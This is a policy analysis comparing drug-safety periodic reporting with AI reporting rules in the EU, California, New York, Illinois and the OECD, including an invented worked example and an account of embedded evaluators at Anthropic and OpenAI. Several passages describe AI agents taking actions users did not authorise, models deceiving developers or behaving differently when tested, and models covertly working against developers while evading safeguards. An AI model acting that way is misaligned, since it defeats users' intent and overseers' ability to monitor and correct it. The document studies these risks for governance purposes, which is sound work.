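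The developer must pass on a summary of whatever it has assessed. The duty doesn't set how often the developer must make assessments, or what they must cover beyond what its own framework promises. A developer that assessed nothing in a quarter could apparently have nothing to summarise.

SB 53 requires a document when a model is released and quarterly summaries about its use inside the company, but no recurring report on its public use. An equivalent drug report would describe how a medicine affected the manufacturer's own staff. Reporting on internal use makes more sense for AI, because a developer may use its strongest model internally for months before release, when outsiders cannot observe it. But the summaries leave out ordinary use, which drug regulators most want to hear about.

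According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, legislators made these summaries confidential and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. The same amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum is 3%, or $600 million. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but the penalty for promising more than it does is small.

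California's urgent reporting requirement is narrower than Europe's. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists the qualifying incidents: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

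A break-in during a test, like those Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, would probably not count as a reportable incident unless it injured someone or the model had deceived its developer. Under the EU code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, without identifying the companies.

### New York and Illinois

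New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, which they did. Like California's law, it covers large frontier developers and relies on a published framework that each developer reviews every year.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in how quickly developers must report safety incidents and which agency oversees them. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office within the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, and the office will also publish its own yearly report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Financial regulators are used to examining companies regularly,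 so the office could come to resemble a drug agency more than California's emergency services do, but that depends on its staff and budget.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, will require developers to have an annual audit by an independent third party. According to 虎嗅网, the law regulates the development of models as well as their release, though its main disclosure duties start at deployment.

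A yearly audit adds an outside account of a company's conduct, while under the other regimes the company writes the only one. Auditors can check whether a company did what it promised, much as drug inspectors do. They are less suited to judging whether a model is safe, because there is no settled standard to audit against. A company could pass every year even if its auditor thought its framework too weak.

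### A US federal proposal and an international questionnaire

The United States nearly had a national reporting rule. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter if they were training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, were building a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions about test results, ownership of the model and protection against theft, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to have to report.

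The proposal rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, and on an executive order by President Biden. The answers would have been confidential. Their purpose was to tell the government what the industry could supply for national defence and how reliable it was, so the reports would have described risks without weighing them against benefits. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department never made the rule final. Of all these schemes, it came closest to a regular exchange between a regulator and developers, because the regulator would have sent questions after each notification.

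The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary reporting framework that opened in February 2025. Organisations fill in a questionnaire about how they follow a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 governments agreed on in 2023 through talks known as the Hiroshima process. The questionnaire covers risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and efforts to use AI for social good.

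The OECD publishes the answers and encourages organisations to update them every year. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, filed the first round in April 2025. Readers can compare companies' answers to the same questions, which is rare. But the answers describe an organisation's practices rather than a particular model, and organisations face no penalty for answering vaguely or not at all.

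### The regimes compared

The table leaves out the Commerce Department's proposal, which never took effect, and Illinois, where the recurring document comes from an auditor.

| | EU drug report | EU code | California | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Authorisation holder | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Volunteers |
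| Main recurring subject | All use of a substance | One model, or several related ones | Risk from internal use | The company's safety framework | The organisation's practices |
| Interval | 6 months to 10 years or more | 6 months for the most capable models, with exemptions | 3 months, or another schedule the company sets | Yearly review | Yearly, encouraged |
| Recipient | EMA and national authorities | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Public; incidents go to the financial regulator | OECD |
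| Early report or update | On request; serious cases in 15 days | When the safety justification weakens; incidents in 2 to 15 days | New or substantially modified model; incidents in 15 days or 24 hours | Incidents in 72 hours | None |
| Public part | Regulator's conclusions | Company's summary, if necessary | Framework and transparency report | Framework | Everything submitted |
| Maximum fine | 5% of EU turnover for EU-wide authorisations; national penalties for others | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
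| Benefit assessment | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Usage figures | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Regulator's written response | Yes | No | No | No | No |

A signatory of the EU code has to show that a model's risks are acceptable in themselves, and an unusually useful model gets no extra allowance. This avoids the problem of comparing unlike benefits and harms, such as a medicine's migraine relief and the liver failure it might cause. But it also gives a company no place to explain what people would lose if it withdrew the model, which a regulator considering a recall would need to know. In its question about social good, the OECD invites examples but doesn't ask anyone to weigh them against harms.

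The code comes closest to requiring usage figures, since the Model Report has to describe "how the model has been used and is expected to be used". An answer such as "mainly for writing software" would seem to satisfy that. The code lists the number of users among the factors that can increase a risk, but doesn't require companies to state it in the report. If a developer reported ten serious incidents in six months, the AI Office would have to send a separate request to find out whether the model had a hundred thousand users or a hundred million.

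No AI regime in the table schedules a verdict on the developer's report either. A developer that sends the AI Office a poor Model Report and hears nothing can't tell whether the office agreed with the report or hasn't read it.

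## What would a benefit-risk report on a deployed AI model say?

The AI laws and codes now in force leave out most of the information on use and benefits that a drug report contains. Researchers have been asking for parts of this information since at least 2023, and some of them took drug regulation as their model.

### Proposals that borrow from drug regulation

One of the most detailed proposals is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and examined how FDA oversees the riskiest class of medical devices, which includes some software. It mainly wants regulators to approve the most capable models before release. After release, developers and the companies that build products on their models would disclose incidents and near misses. Developers would keep a risk assessment in the model's documentation throughout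 its life, and independent experts would audit models repeatedly. The institute says FDA reviews a sample of usage, complaint and other data on the riskiest devices about every six months, but the institute's 16 recommendations do not include a scheduled report written by the developer. The institute concedes that it interviewed few people and that many of them may strongly support an FDA model.

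The AI Now Institute, an American research group, summarized its work on drug regulation in *FDA for AI* (2024). It says documentation rules like FDA's would be a "step-change" for AI. It is more doubtful about FDA as a model once a product is on sale, because the agency's powers are much weaker then than before approval. It also thinks general-purpose models fit the drug system badly, since nobody knows all the uses a regulator would have to judge, and suggests that financial regulation or emissions monitoring may offer better lessons there. It wants regulators to monitor AI systems more actively but leaves open how.

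In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues make the proposal closest in content to a periodic drug report. Developers would give governments usage trends and statistics, risk assessments from before and after release, and accounts of incidents and near misses. They would also describe their safeguards, including any that failed or that the company did not adopt. Other developers would receive the information on risks and safeguards, but only if they contributed their own. Kolt and colleagues do not set a schedule. They ask whether reports should be due a certain number of days before or after release or when a model reaches a threshold of capability or risk, and whether different recipients should get reports at different intervals.

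Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote the Ada Lovelace report, later focused on the period after release. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) calls on governments to require monitoring and reporting. It divides the information into who uses a model, how people use it and what harm results, and it includes a mock-up of a report. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists specific figures that governments could request. Among other arrangements, it suggests a regular stream of aggregated data, like the one the UK's statistics office receives from payment companies.

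A different tradition uses safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Some industries update safety cases throughout a system's life. In the paper's sketch for AI, the developer writes a new case once the model has improved by more than a stated margin, rather than on a fixed schedule.

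These authors disagree about whether reporting would hurt the companies that do it. Kolt and colleagues worry that disclosure could expose developers to lawsuits and discourage them from testing rigorously, so they propose legal protection for companies that report. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation lowers the legal risk for responsible developers. Both could be right, because good records help companies that took care and hurt those that did not. Careless companies therefore have a stronger reason to write vague reports.

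None of these authors seems to propose the PBRER format itself for AI, though someone else may have. Kolt and colleagues' categories include much of what the drug report covers on use, incidents and precautions, but there is no category for benefits.

### The drug headings applied to a model

| Drug heading | AI counterpart | What a developer usually holds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Users, sessions and agent hours | Session logs, billing records | Purpose of use; the people behind business accounts |
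| Reference safety information | System card and usage policy | Both documents | A dated list of known harms and their frequency |
| Signals | New kinds of misuse or unsanctioned action | Complaints, filter alerts, transcripts | A rule for what counts as a signal |
| Effectiveness of risk minimisation | Whether the safeguards work | Test results, blocked requests, closed accounts | Harm that nobody noticed |
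| Benefits | What people gain from the model | Ratings, completed tasks | A comparison with doing without it |
| Late-breaking information | Events after the cut-off date | Incident records, new versions | A duty to include them |

**Exposure.** A developer that runs a model on its own servers can measure the model's use far better than a drug company that has to estimate patient numbers from sales, because the servers can log every session.

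Choosing a unit for measuring use is harder. Stein and colleagues suggest the size of the user base and the total volume of requests, which they admit is coarse. For harms to the user, such as bad medical advice, the number of users is probably the best measure. Hours of work may be better for harms caused by an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. An agent that works for 12 hours has more chances to do damage than one that works for a minute. If the average session doubles in length and the number of incidents per session stays the same, the rate per hour halves, so a developer could report both rates.

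The developer's customers hold much of the information it lacks. A single business account may represent 10,000 employees, and when another company builds a product on the model, the developer sees the requests but may not know who sent them or why. Stein and colleagues therefore expect the company running the model to report volume by industry and region, and the company making the application to report the purpose of requests and how often the model uses tools. Part 12 of the drug report can include findings that business partners supply under contract, and a developer could put a similar clause in its largest customers' contracts.

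Sorting sessions by purpose also requires a person or software to read them. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. A periodic report reduces this problem because the regulator needs only totals, so the developer can do the sorting itself. If the developer can't sort some sessions because a customer has paid it not to keep the data, it should report how many. The sample exposure tables in EMA's edition of the drug guideline similarly have columns for patients whose age or dose is unknown.

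EU law already uses a count of customers for another purpose, to help decide which general-purpose AI models pose systemic risk. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it, as Kierans and colleagues note.

**Reference safety information.** A developer has a system card and a usage policy, which tells people what they may not do, but neither lists known harms in a form the company could check new ones against. If a system card says only that an agent "sometimes takes actions the user did not request", almost any later incident will look like a known problem.

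The reference document would have to describe each known failure, including its severity and frequency. The drug rule on severity would then work quite well. If the document listed agents deleting files without permission, an agent transferring money without permission would be a new signal, just as liver failure is a new signal for a tablet known only to raise liver enzymes.

The document also needs a version number, because the model changes. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers write down their planned changes and share them with the companies that depend on the model. A substantial change outside the plan would trigger extra checks. The institute took this idea from the FDA's treatment of medical software, which also changes.

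**Signals.** Developers can learn of new kinds of misuse from complaints, filter alerts, transcript searches or outside researchers. In drug reports, a regulator's question can also count as a signal. If the regulator asked the company to watch for a problem that never appeared, the company reports that too. AI developers would benefit from copying this, since an outsider who raises a concern now may never learn whether anyone looked into it.

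Closing a signal would work differently than it does for medicines, because a developer can often change the product, while a drug company can't remove liver toxicity from a molecule. If an update stops agents from transferring money, the version on sale no longer has the problem, though some customers may still use the old one. A later update could also bring the behaviour back, so a closed signal would need a retest with each significant update, and the table should show the result.

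The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of how well a model's safeguards work. If the number doubles, the filters may have improved, or twice as many people may be trying to misuse the model. It is more informative for the developer to send its own system known harmful requests, disguised as ordinary traffic, and report the share that gets through. The developer should also report how many harmless requests the filters refuse, because those refusals reduce the model's benefits.

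A developer would also use this heading to admit that a safeguard was off. If it had to state every six months what share of sessions each safeguard covered, it might sooner find a gap like the one in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters.

**Late-breaking information.** This heading would carry over almost unchanged. It would cover anything important that happened between the cut-off date and publication, including serious incidents, newly discovered ways around the safeguards, and significant changes to the model or its reference document. It matters more for AI than for medicines, because a company may replace the model while still writing the report.

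### An invented example: unsanctioned actions

In this invented example, a company sells an AI agent that customers use for coding (writing software) or browsing (carrying out tasks on websites). An unsanctioned action is one the customer did not authorise, such as ordering a product when the customer only asked for its price. The company has written two reports, each covering six months.

The first period had 12 recorded incidents in 4 million sessions, and the second had 30 in 20 million. A critic could point out that incidents more than doubled, and the company could answer that the rate halved, from 3.0 to 1.5 per million sessions. Both are correct, and a reader who has only the totals would probably side with the company.

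| Use | Period 1 incidents | Period 1 sessions | Rate per million | Period 2 incidents | Period 2 sessions | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 | 3 million | 1.0 | 6 | 18 million | 0.33 |
| Browsing | 9 | 1 million | 9.0 | 24 | 2 million | 12.0 |
| All | 12 | 4 million | 3.0 | 30 | 20 million | 1.5 |

The rate for browsing rose by a third. The overall rate fell because coding, which is much safer, grew from 75% of sessions to 90%. Each overall rate is an average of the two uses, weighted by their shares:

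$$
0.75 \times 1.0 + 0.25 \times 9.0 = 3.0 \qquad\qquad 0.90 \times 0.33 + 0.10 \times 12.0 = 1.5
$$

If the shares had stayed as they were in the first period, the second period's rates would have given an overall rate of

$$
0.75 \times 0.33 + 0.25 \times 12.0 = 3.25
$$

which is slightly higher than the original 3.0. So the company can't claim that its agent has become twice as safe. It has become safer at coding and possibly more dangerous at browsing, and many more people are using it for coding.

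The word "possibly" is needed because the numbers are small. If the true browsing rate had not changed, the second period would still have contained 24 or more of the 33 browsing incidents about 30% of the time. The improvement in coding is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce a fall that large about 13% of the time. The drop in the overall rate is the most statistically convincing of the three changes, since chance alone would produce a drop that large only about 4% of the time. But it is also the misleading one, and more data would make it look even more reliable.

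The difference between the two uses is much clearer than the change over time. Over both periods, browsing produced 33 incidents in 3 million sessions (11 per million) and coding produced 9 in 21 million (0.43 per million), so a browsing session is about 26 times as likely to lead to an incident. The company would open a signal for unsanctioned actions during browsing and assess the benefits and risks of the two uses separately.

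It could also divide browsing further, for example into sessions in which the agent could spend money and sessions in which it could not. But a company that tries 50 divisions will find some alarming rates by chance, and one that wants a reassuring answer can look for a division that provides it. The drug guideline offers a sensible compromise in which companies add exposure figures for a subgroup, beyond the standard categories, when the reports point to a signal there.

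The company also needs to say how it found the incidents. Suppose its search caught a third of browsing incidents in the first period and, after an upgrade, half of them in the second. The true rates would then be 27 and 24 per million, so browsing would have become slightly safer. Drug companies have a similar problem with under-reporting and can do little about it. The AI company may still have the old transcripts, in which case it can run the new search on the first period and publish both results. It could not do this if it deleted its transcripts after a month.

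An AI company can also test a precaution more directly than a drug company that asks doctors whether they read a warning letter. For example, it could make the agent ask for confirmation before every purchase in a random half of the next 2 million browsing sessions. If this halved the rate of 12 incidents per million sessions, the company would expect 12 incidents without confirmation and 6 with it. But if confirmation had no effect, the half with it would still have 6 or fewer of the 18 incidents about 12% of the time. With 10 million sessions, the expected counts would be 60 and 30, and a gap that wide would occur by chance only about once in a thousand trials. So even a company with millions of users may need more than one reporting interval to show that a precaution against a rare event works.

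### Benefits without approved uses

Under the drug rules, a benefit-risk report covers harms from any use of a medicine but benefits only from approved uses. A general-purpose model has no approved uses, only a usage policy that forbids some uses and allows the rest. If a regulator applied the drug rule literally, the benefits section of a report on such a model would be empty.

The uses a company advertises could take the place of approved ones. The AI Now Institute points out that the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, can already ask AI companies to support their claims about their products. A developer that markets its model for coding would have to show that the model helps people code. If it doesn't advertise the model for medical advice, it could claim no benefit from that advice, but any harm from it would still count. That would be a little unfair if the model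 gives good medical advice, but it would also give the company a reason to study that use properly or discourage it.

The company would then need a measure of success for each use. Before a drug trial begins, FDA and the drugmaker agree on the outcomes that will show whether the medicine works. The AI Now Institute contrasts this with red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Red teaming covers only risks, and the AI company chooses its own measures. For coding, a reasonable measure might be how long programmers take to finish working software with and without the agent.

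Most figures on AI's benefits lack this kind of comparison. Kolt and colleagues' list of biosecurity information includes how much a model improves on existing methods that don't involve AI, because a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. The same test should apply to benefits. People would lose little if a model disappeared and a rival did the job equally well, just as the migraine tablet was worth less to patients who had a good alternative. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on downtime because people who rely on a model suffer when it stops. These figures could also show how much those people needed the model, if combined with data on what they did during the outage.

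Adding up all of a model's benefits is probably hopeless, but a developer rarely has to choose between keeping the whole model and withdrawing it. More often it has to decide whether to add a safeguard or restrict a feature, which is much easier to assess. In the invented example, suppose the confirmation step adds 15 seconds to each of 2 million browsing sessions, or about 8,300 hours in total. If the step prevents 12 of the 24 incidents, avoiding each one takes nearly 700 hours of customers' time. That seems excessive if the typical incident is an unwanted order for socks, but worthwhile if it is an unwanted sale of someone's shares. The report would therefore need to describe the incidents as well as count them.

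The people who benefit may also differ from the people at risk. A patient who takes a tablet gets both the relief and the side effects, but the AI Now Institute notes that those who use an AI system are often not those it is used on. A recruiter may save an hour by letting a model screen applications, while a good applicant loses a job. A drug-style balance would treat the gain and the loss as if they fell to the same person, so the benefits section should identify who receives each benefit and who bears each harm.

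### Causation when users adapt

A drug company judges whether a medicine caused a problem partly by what happens when a patient stops taking it and then restarts. An AI developer can run a similar test without putting anyone at risk. If an agent placed an order that nobody wanted, the developer can rebuild the situation in a test environment and run the old and new versions of the agent through it a hundred times each. The results could still mislead if the test environment differs from the real website, or if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

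This method works for what the model does by itself, but much less well when people are involved, because they respond to the model and its safeguards. Suppose a developer adds a filter against fraudulent emails, and requests for such emails fall by 80% over the next six months. Some fraudsters may have given up, while others may have learned to phrase their requests so that the filter misses them or moved to a rival's model. The developer's data would look much the same in each case, but the public is safer only if fraudsters gave up.

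A drug company doesn't face this difficulty, because the liver's reaction to a drug doesn't adapt to evade a warning. The AI developer could look for disguised requests by running an improved search over old transcripts, but it can't see what happens on a rival's model. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing risk information among developers that contribute their own, which would help. If one company's fraud requests fell while another's rose, a reader with both reports could at least suspect that the same people had moved.

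Ordinary users also adapt. As customers come to trust the browsing agent, more of them may let it use their saved payment details, and it will then make more costly mistakes even if the model hasn't changed. The company should count these harms even if it is tempted to call them user error, just as drug companies count harms from unapproved use. A product is more dangerous when it leads people to trust it more than they should.

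A harm may come from the model, from an application another company built on it, or from the way a customer set it up. The AI Now Institute says it is difficult to establish where in a system's development a harm entered, and considers proof of causation a significant barrier to enforcement. The drug rule on suspected reactions may help, since a developer could likewise report that it suspects its model caused a harm, without proof, and state how confident it is.

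### Catastrophic risks with no past cases

Periodic reports on medicines also cover harms that no patient taking the drug has had. Under the international guideline, a potential risk can be based on laboratory findings not yet seen in people, or on harm caused by similar medicines. The AI counterparts would be tests that reveal a dangerous ability and incidents involving another company's model.

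But the format gives little help in estimating how likely such a harm is. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if a model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. They offer the figure only as an illustration. If a model has been on sale for three years without such an event, that record rules out, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 63%. Supporting the 1 in 10 million figure would take about 30 million years without an event, so exposure data and counts of past cases are not much use here.

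A safety case avoids this problem because it rests on what the model can do. In the sketch, the developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The argument holds only within a safety margin, which allows for a year's expected improvement from better prompts and surrounding software, and for a limited amount of further training.

A recurring report could check whether those conditions still hold. At each cut-off date, the developer would state how much of the margin the model had used, whether anyone had shown it doing something the argument assumed it couldn't, and whether any near miss contradicted the argument. This would be more informative than reporting that no catastrophe had occurred. It would also have the weaknesses of safety cases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who say that safety cases give false assurance, and there is little empirical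 evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do.

It is probably a mistake to weigh catastrophic risks against benefits the way a drug company does. A 1 in 10 million chance per year of 1,000 deaths is an expected 0.0001 deaths per year, and almost any useful product would outweigh that. But the real event could kill far more than 1,000 people, and the probability is a judgement that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A developer could make almost any model look worthwhile by choosing a low enough probability. For catastrophic risks, a benefit-risk report on a model could follow the EU code of practice and give no credit for benefits. It could still weigh benefits against harms that people can count.

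### Models whose use nobody can count

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer then loses most of the data that the other headings depend on. If a cloud company runs the model for its customers, that company still has usage records, as Stein and colleagues point out. If people run it on their own computers, there are many small operators and usage data is hard to collect at scale.

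Downloads are a much worse measure of a model's use than sales are of a medicine's. One tablet treats one patient for one day, but a single download could serve nobody or a million people. The developer also has no transcripts to search for incidents, so it lacks both the incident count and the amount of use needed to calculate a rate. In the invented example, it would have learned of the 33 browsing incidents only if customers complained, and it couldn't have compared them with coding.

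People also retrain downloaded models, and some remove the safeguards. Counterfeit drugs are a rough equivalent, but a drug company isn't responsible for what someone else puts in a tablet. A developer that releases weights knows that people will modify them, so its risk assessment should cover modified versions. Before each report, the developer could remove the safeguards itself using the best published methods, then test what the model can do. A new method for removing safeguards would count as late-breaking information.

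A developer could recover some of the exposure data by requiring, as a licence condition, that anyone who runs the model for more than a certain number of users send it totals by type of use every six months. Large cloud companies would probably comply, but people who intend to misuse the model would not. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes going further by having hosting companies and platforms evaluate how the models they carry are used, remove models that cause serious harm and alert regulators to any they can't remove.

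The developer would still have to write "unknown" for much of the exposure section. It should complete the other sections, because test results, known failures, published incidents and evidence of benefit don't depend on counting users. Without exposure figures, though, readers couldn't compare the harm rates of open and closed models. Ten known incidents might be nearly all that occurred with a closed model but a small fraction of those that occurred with an open one.

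## How often should an AI report be due, and who should assess it?

A drug company's report has a due date and an assessor who has to respond to it. A recurring AI report would need both, and more frequent reports would need more people to read them.

### The drug calendar applied to GPT-5.5

OpenAI released its model GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT on 14 October. Under the drug rules for a new product, the first data lock point would fall six months after release, on 23 October. OpenAI would then have 70 days to write the report, until 1 January 2027, 79 days after the model's planned removal from ChatGPT. If a regulator then took the 120 days that PRAC has, it would finish its assessment on 1 May 2027, more than a year after the release.

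The report would still have some use, because GPT-5.5 was to stay in the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. But much of the report would describe people who had already moved to a newer model. The newer model would have its own birth date, so its first report might also arrive after OpenAI had replaced it. ChatGPT could therefore run for years without a current report on the model behind it.

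A shorter reporting interval would help. With a lock point after three months and 30 days to write, which is Anthropic's limit, the report would be due on 22 August, 53 days before the planned removal. But three months is a short time to learn about rare harms. It may also leave too little time for good work, which is why Anthropic gave up its three-month testing interval.

Drug regulators avoid part of this problem by setting one reporting schedule for each active substance rather than for each new tablet. A similar rule for AI would base the schedule on something that lasts longer than a model, such as the product or the developer.

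### Four ways to set the date

| Design | First report on GPT-5.5 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A six-month clock for each model | 1 January 2027 | Many users have already left |
| One clock for each developer, on Anthropic's dates | 14 August 2026 | New models crowd out old ones |
| Updates after a change or incident | When OpenAI saw a reason, or never | The developer judges whether the reason exists |
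| Fixed dates for each developer, plus updates | 14 August 2026 at the latest | More rules to enforce |

Giving each model its own reporting schedule keeps the evidence on each one separate. Incidents and sessions for GPT-5.5 would go into one record, and a developer couldn't hide a bad model among several good ones. The drawback is the number of reports. A developer that releases a model every two months and keeps each on sale for a year would have six models on sale at any time. At two reports per model a year, it would owe 12 reports a year, many repeating the same account of its safeguards.

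A single reporting schedule for all of a developer's models would cut this to two reports a year. If OpenAI had reported on the same dates as Anthropic, its August report would have covered GPT-5.5's first 83 days and appeared two months before the model was due to be removed from ChatGPT. Even short-lived models would be reviewed. However, a developer will write most about its newest model, as Anthropic did in August. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring separate exposure and incident figures for every model still in use.

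Updates after a change or incident put the effort where something new has happened, which is what Microsoft wanted from the EU code. But somebody has to decide that the change is big enough. One way for Anthropic's models to cross its threshold for automated research is to double the pace of AI progress. In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at the company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

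People can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as double. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the models appear to have already crossed the threshold, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The answer also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

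The developer also has a reason to conclude that nothing has been triggered. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because this would have required costly precautions or a pause. Mowshowitz expects a developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

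The fourth design keeps the developer's fixed dates and adds updates between them. It seems the best of the four, because fixed dates make the developer look for problems nobody has noticed, and updates cover urgent news. Anthropic's training schedule shows the need for both. Three internal models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. The August report covered Model 2, but the other two finished too late to be included. With fixed dates alone, Anthropic could have used them for months before reporting on them.

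Anthropic's policy already combines scheduled reports with updates, but Anthropic controls both. Under a system closer to the drug rules, a regulator would set the dates and could demand an early report even if the developer had decided that no threshold had been crossed.

### Should old models report less often?

The EU's EURD list lets companies report less often on most old medicines. Part of the reasoning also applies to AI. Assessors have limited time, and they may learn less each month about a model that has been on sale for two years. People who want to misuse AI will also tend to prefer a newer, more capable model if they can get one.

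But a model's age is a worse guide to how often reports should be due than a medicine's age is. A company that connected GPT-5.5 to a customer database through the API in 2027 would create risks that no report on the model's first six months could cover. The model would be the same, but new software could let it work for hours by itself or spend money. Drug regulators shorten the interval between reports when they approve a medicine for new patients, and a new kind of tool access could shorten it for a model. The developer might not know what its customers have built, but it can measure what share of requests involve tools, and a sharp rise in that share could make the next report due sooner.

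Counting from the release date also misses the time when only the developer's staff use the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some models are never released. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic intends Model 2 for internal use only, so a clock that started at release would never start for it. Starting the clock at the first large-scale internal use would fix this. The yearly reports that drug companies write during clinical trials are a precedent.

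The developer of an open-weight model can't end the reporting by withdrawing the model. A yearly report on known incidents, new ways to remove the safeguards and newly built tools would probably be enough, unless someone showed that the model could do something dangerous. The developer may eventually lose interest or go out of business. EU drug regulators can make generic companies report when the original product leaves the market, but an open model may have no other company to do this, so a public body might have to take over.

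An old model could therefore move from six-monthly to yearly reports if its use is steady or falling, its access to tools has changed little, and no serious question is open. GPT-5.5 might qualify after a year or so in the API. These conditions are based on reasoning, because nobody has yet measured how quickly the rate of new findings about a model falls.

### What came of the September pledges

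In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development and pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to.

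Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that hold shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally.

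Accenture may meet those criteria, because it is a large firm with many other clients. But Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Accenture therefore seems to fail the standard that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

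METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic gives an idea of what deep access can produce, though McCandlish says it began before the pledge and is separate from it. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so make the risks worse. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public but a poor one to keep it from an assessor, and METR did see it.

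OpenAI's programme started badly. In October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever their contracts allow.

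On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); in a second assessment, the monitoring of models | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
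| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site; models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The assessors get things that outsiders rarely see, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from them. OpenAI cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work essential to the deal.

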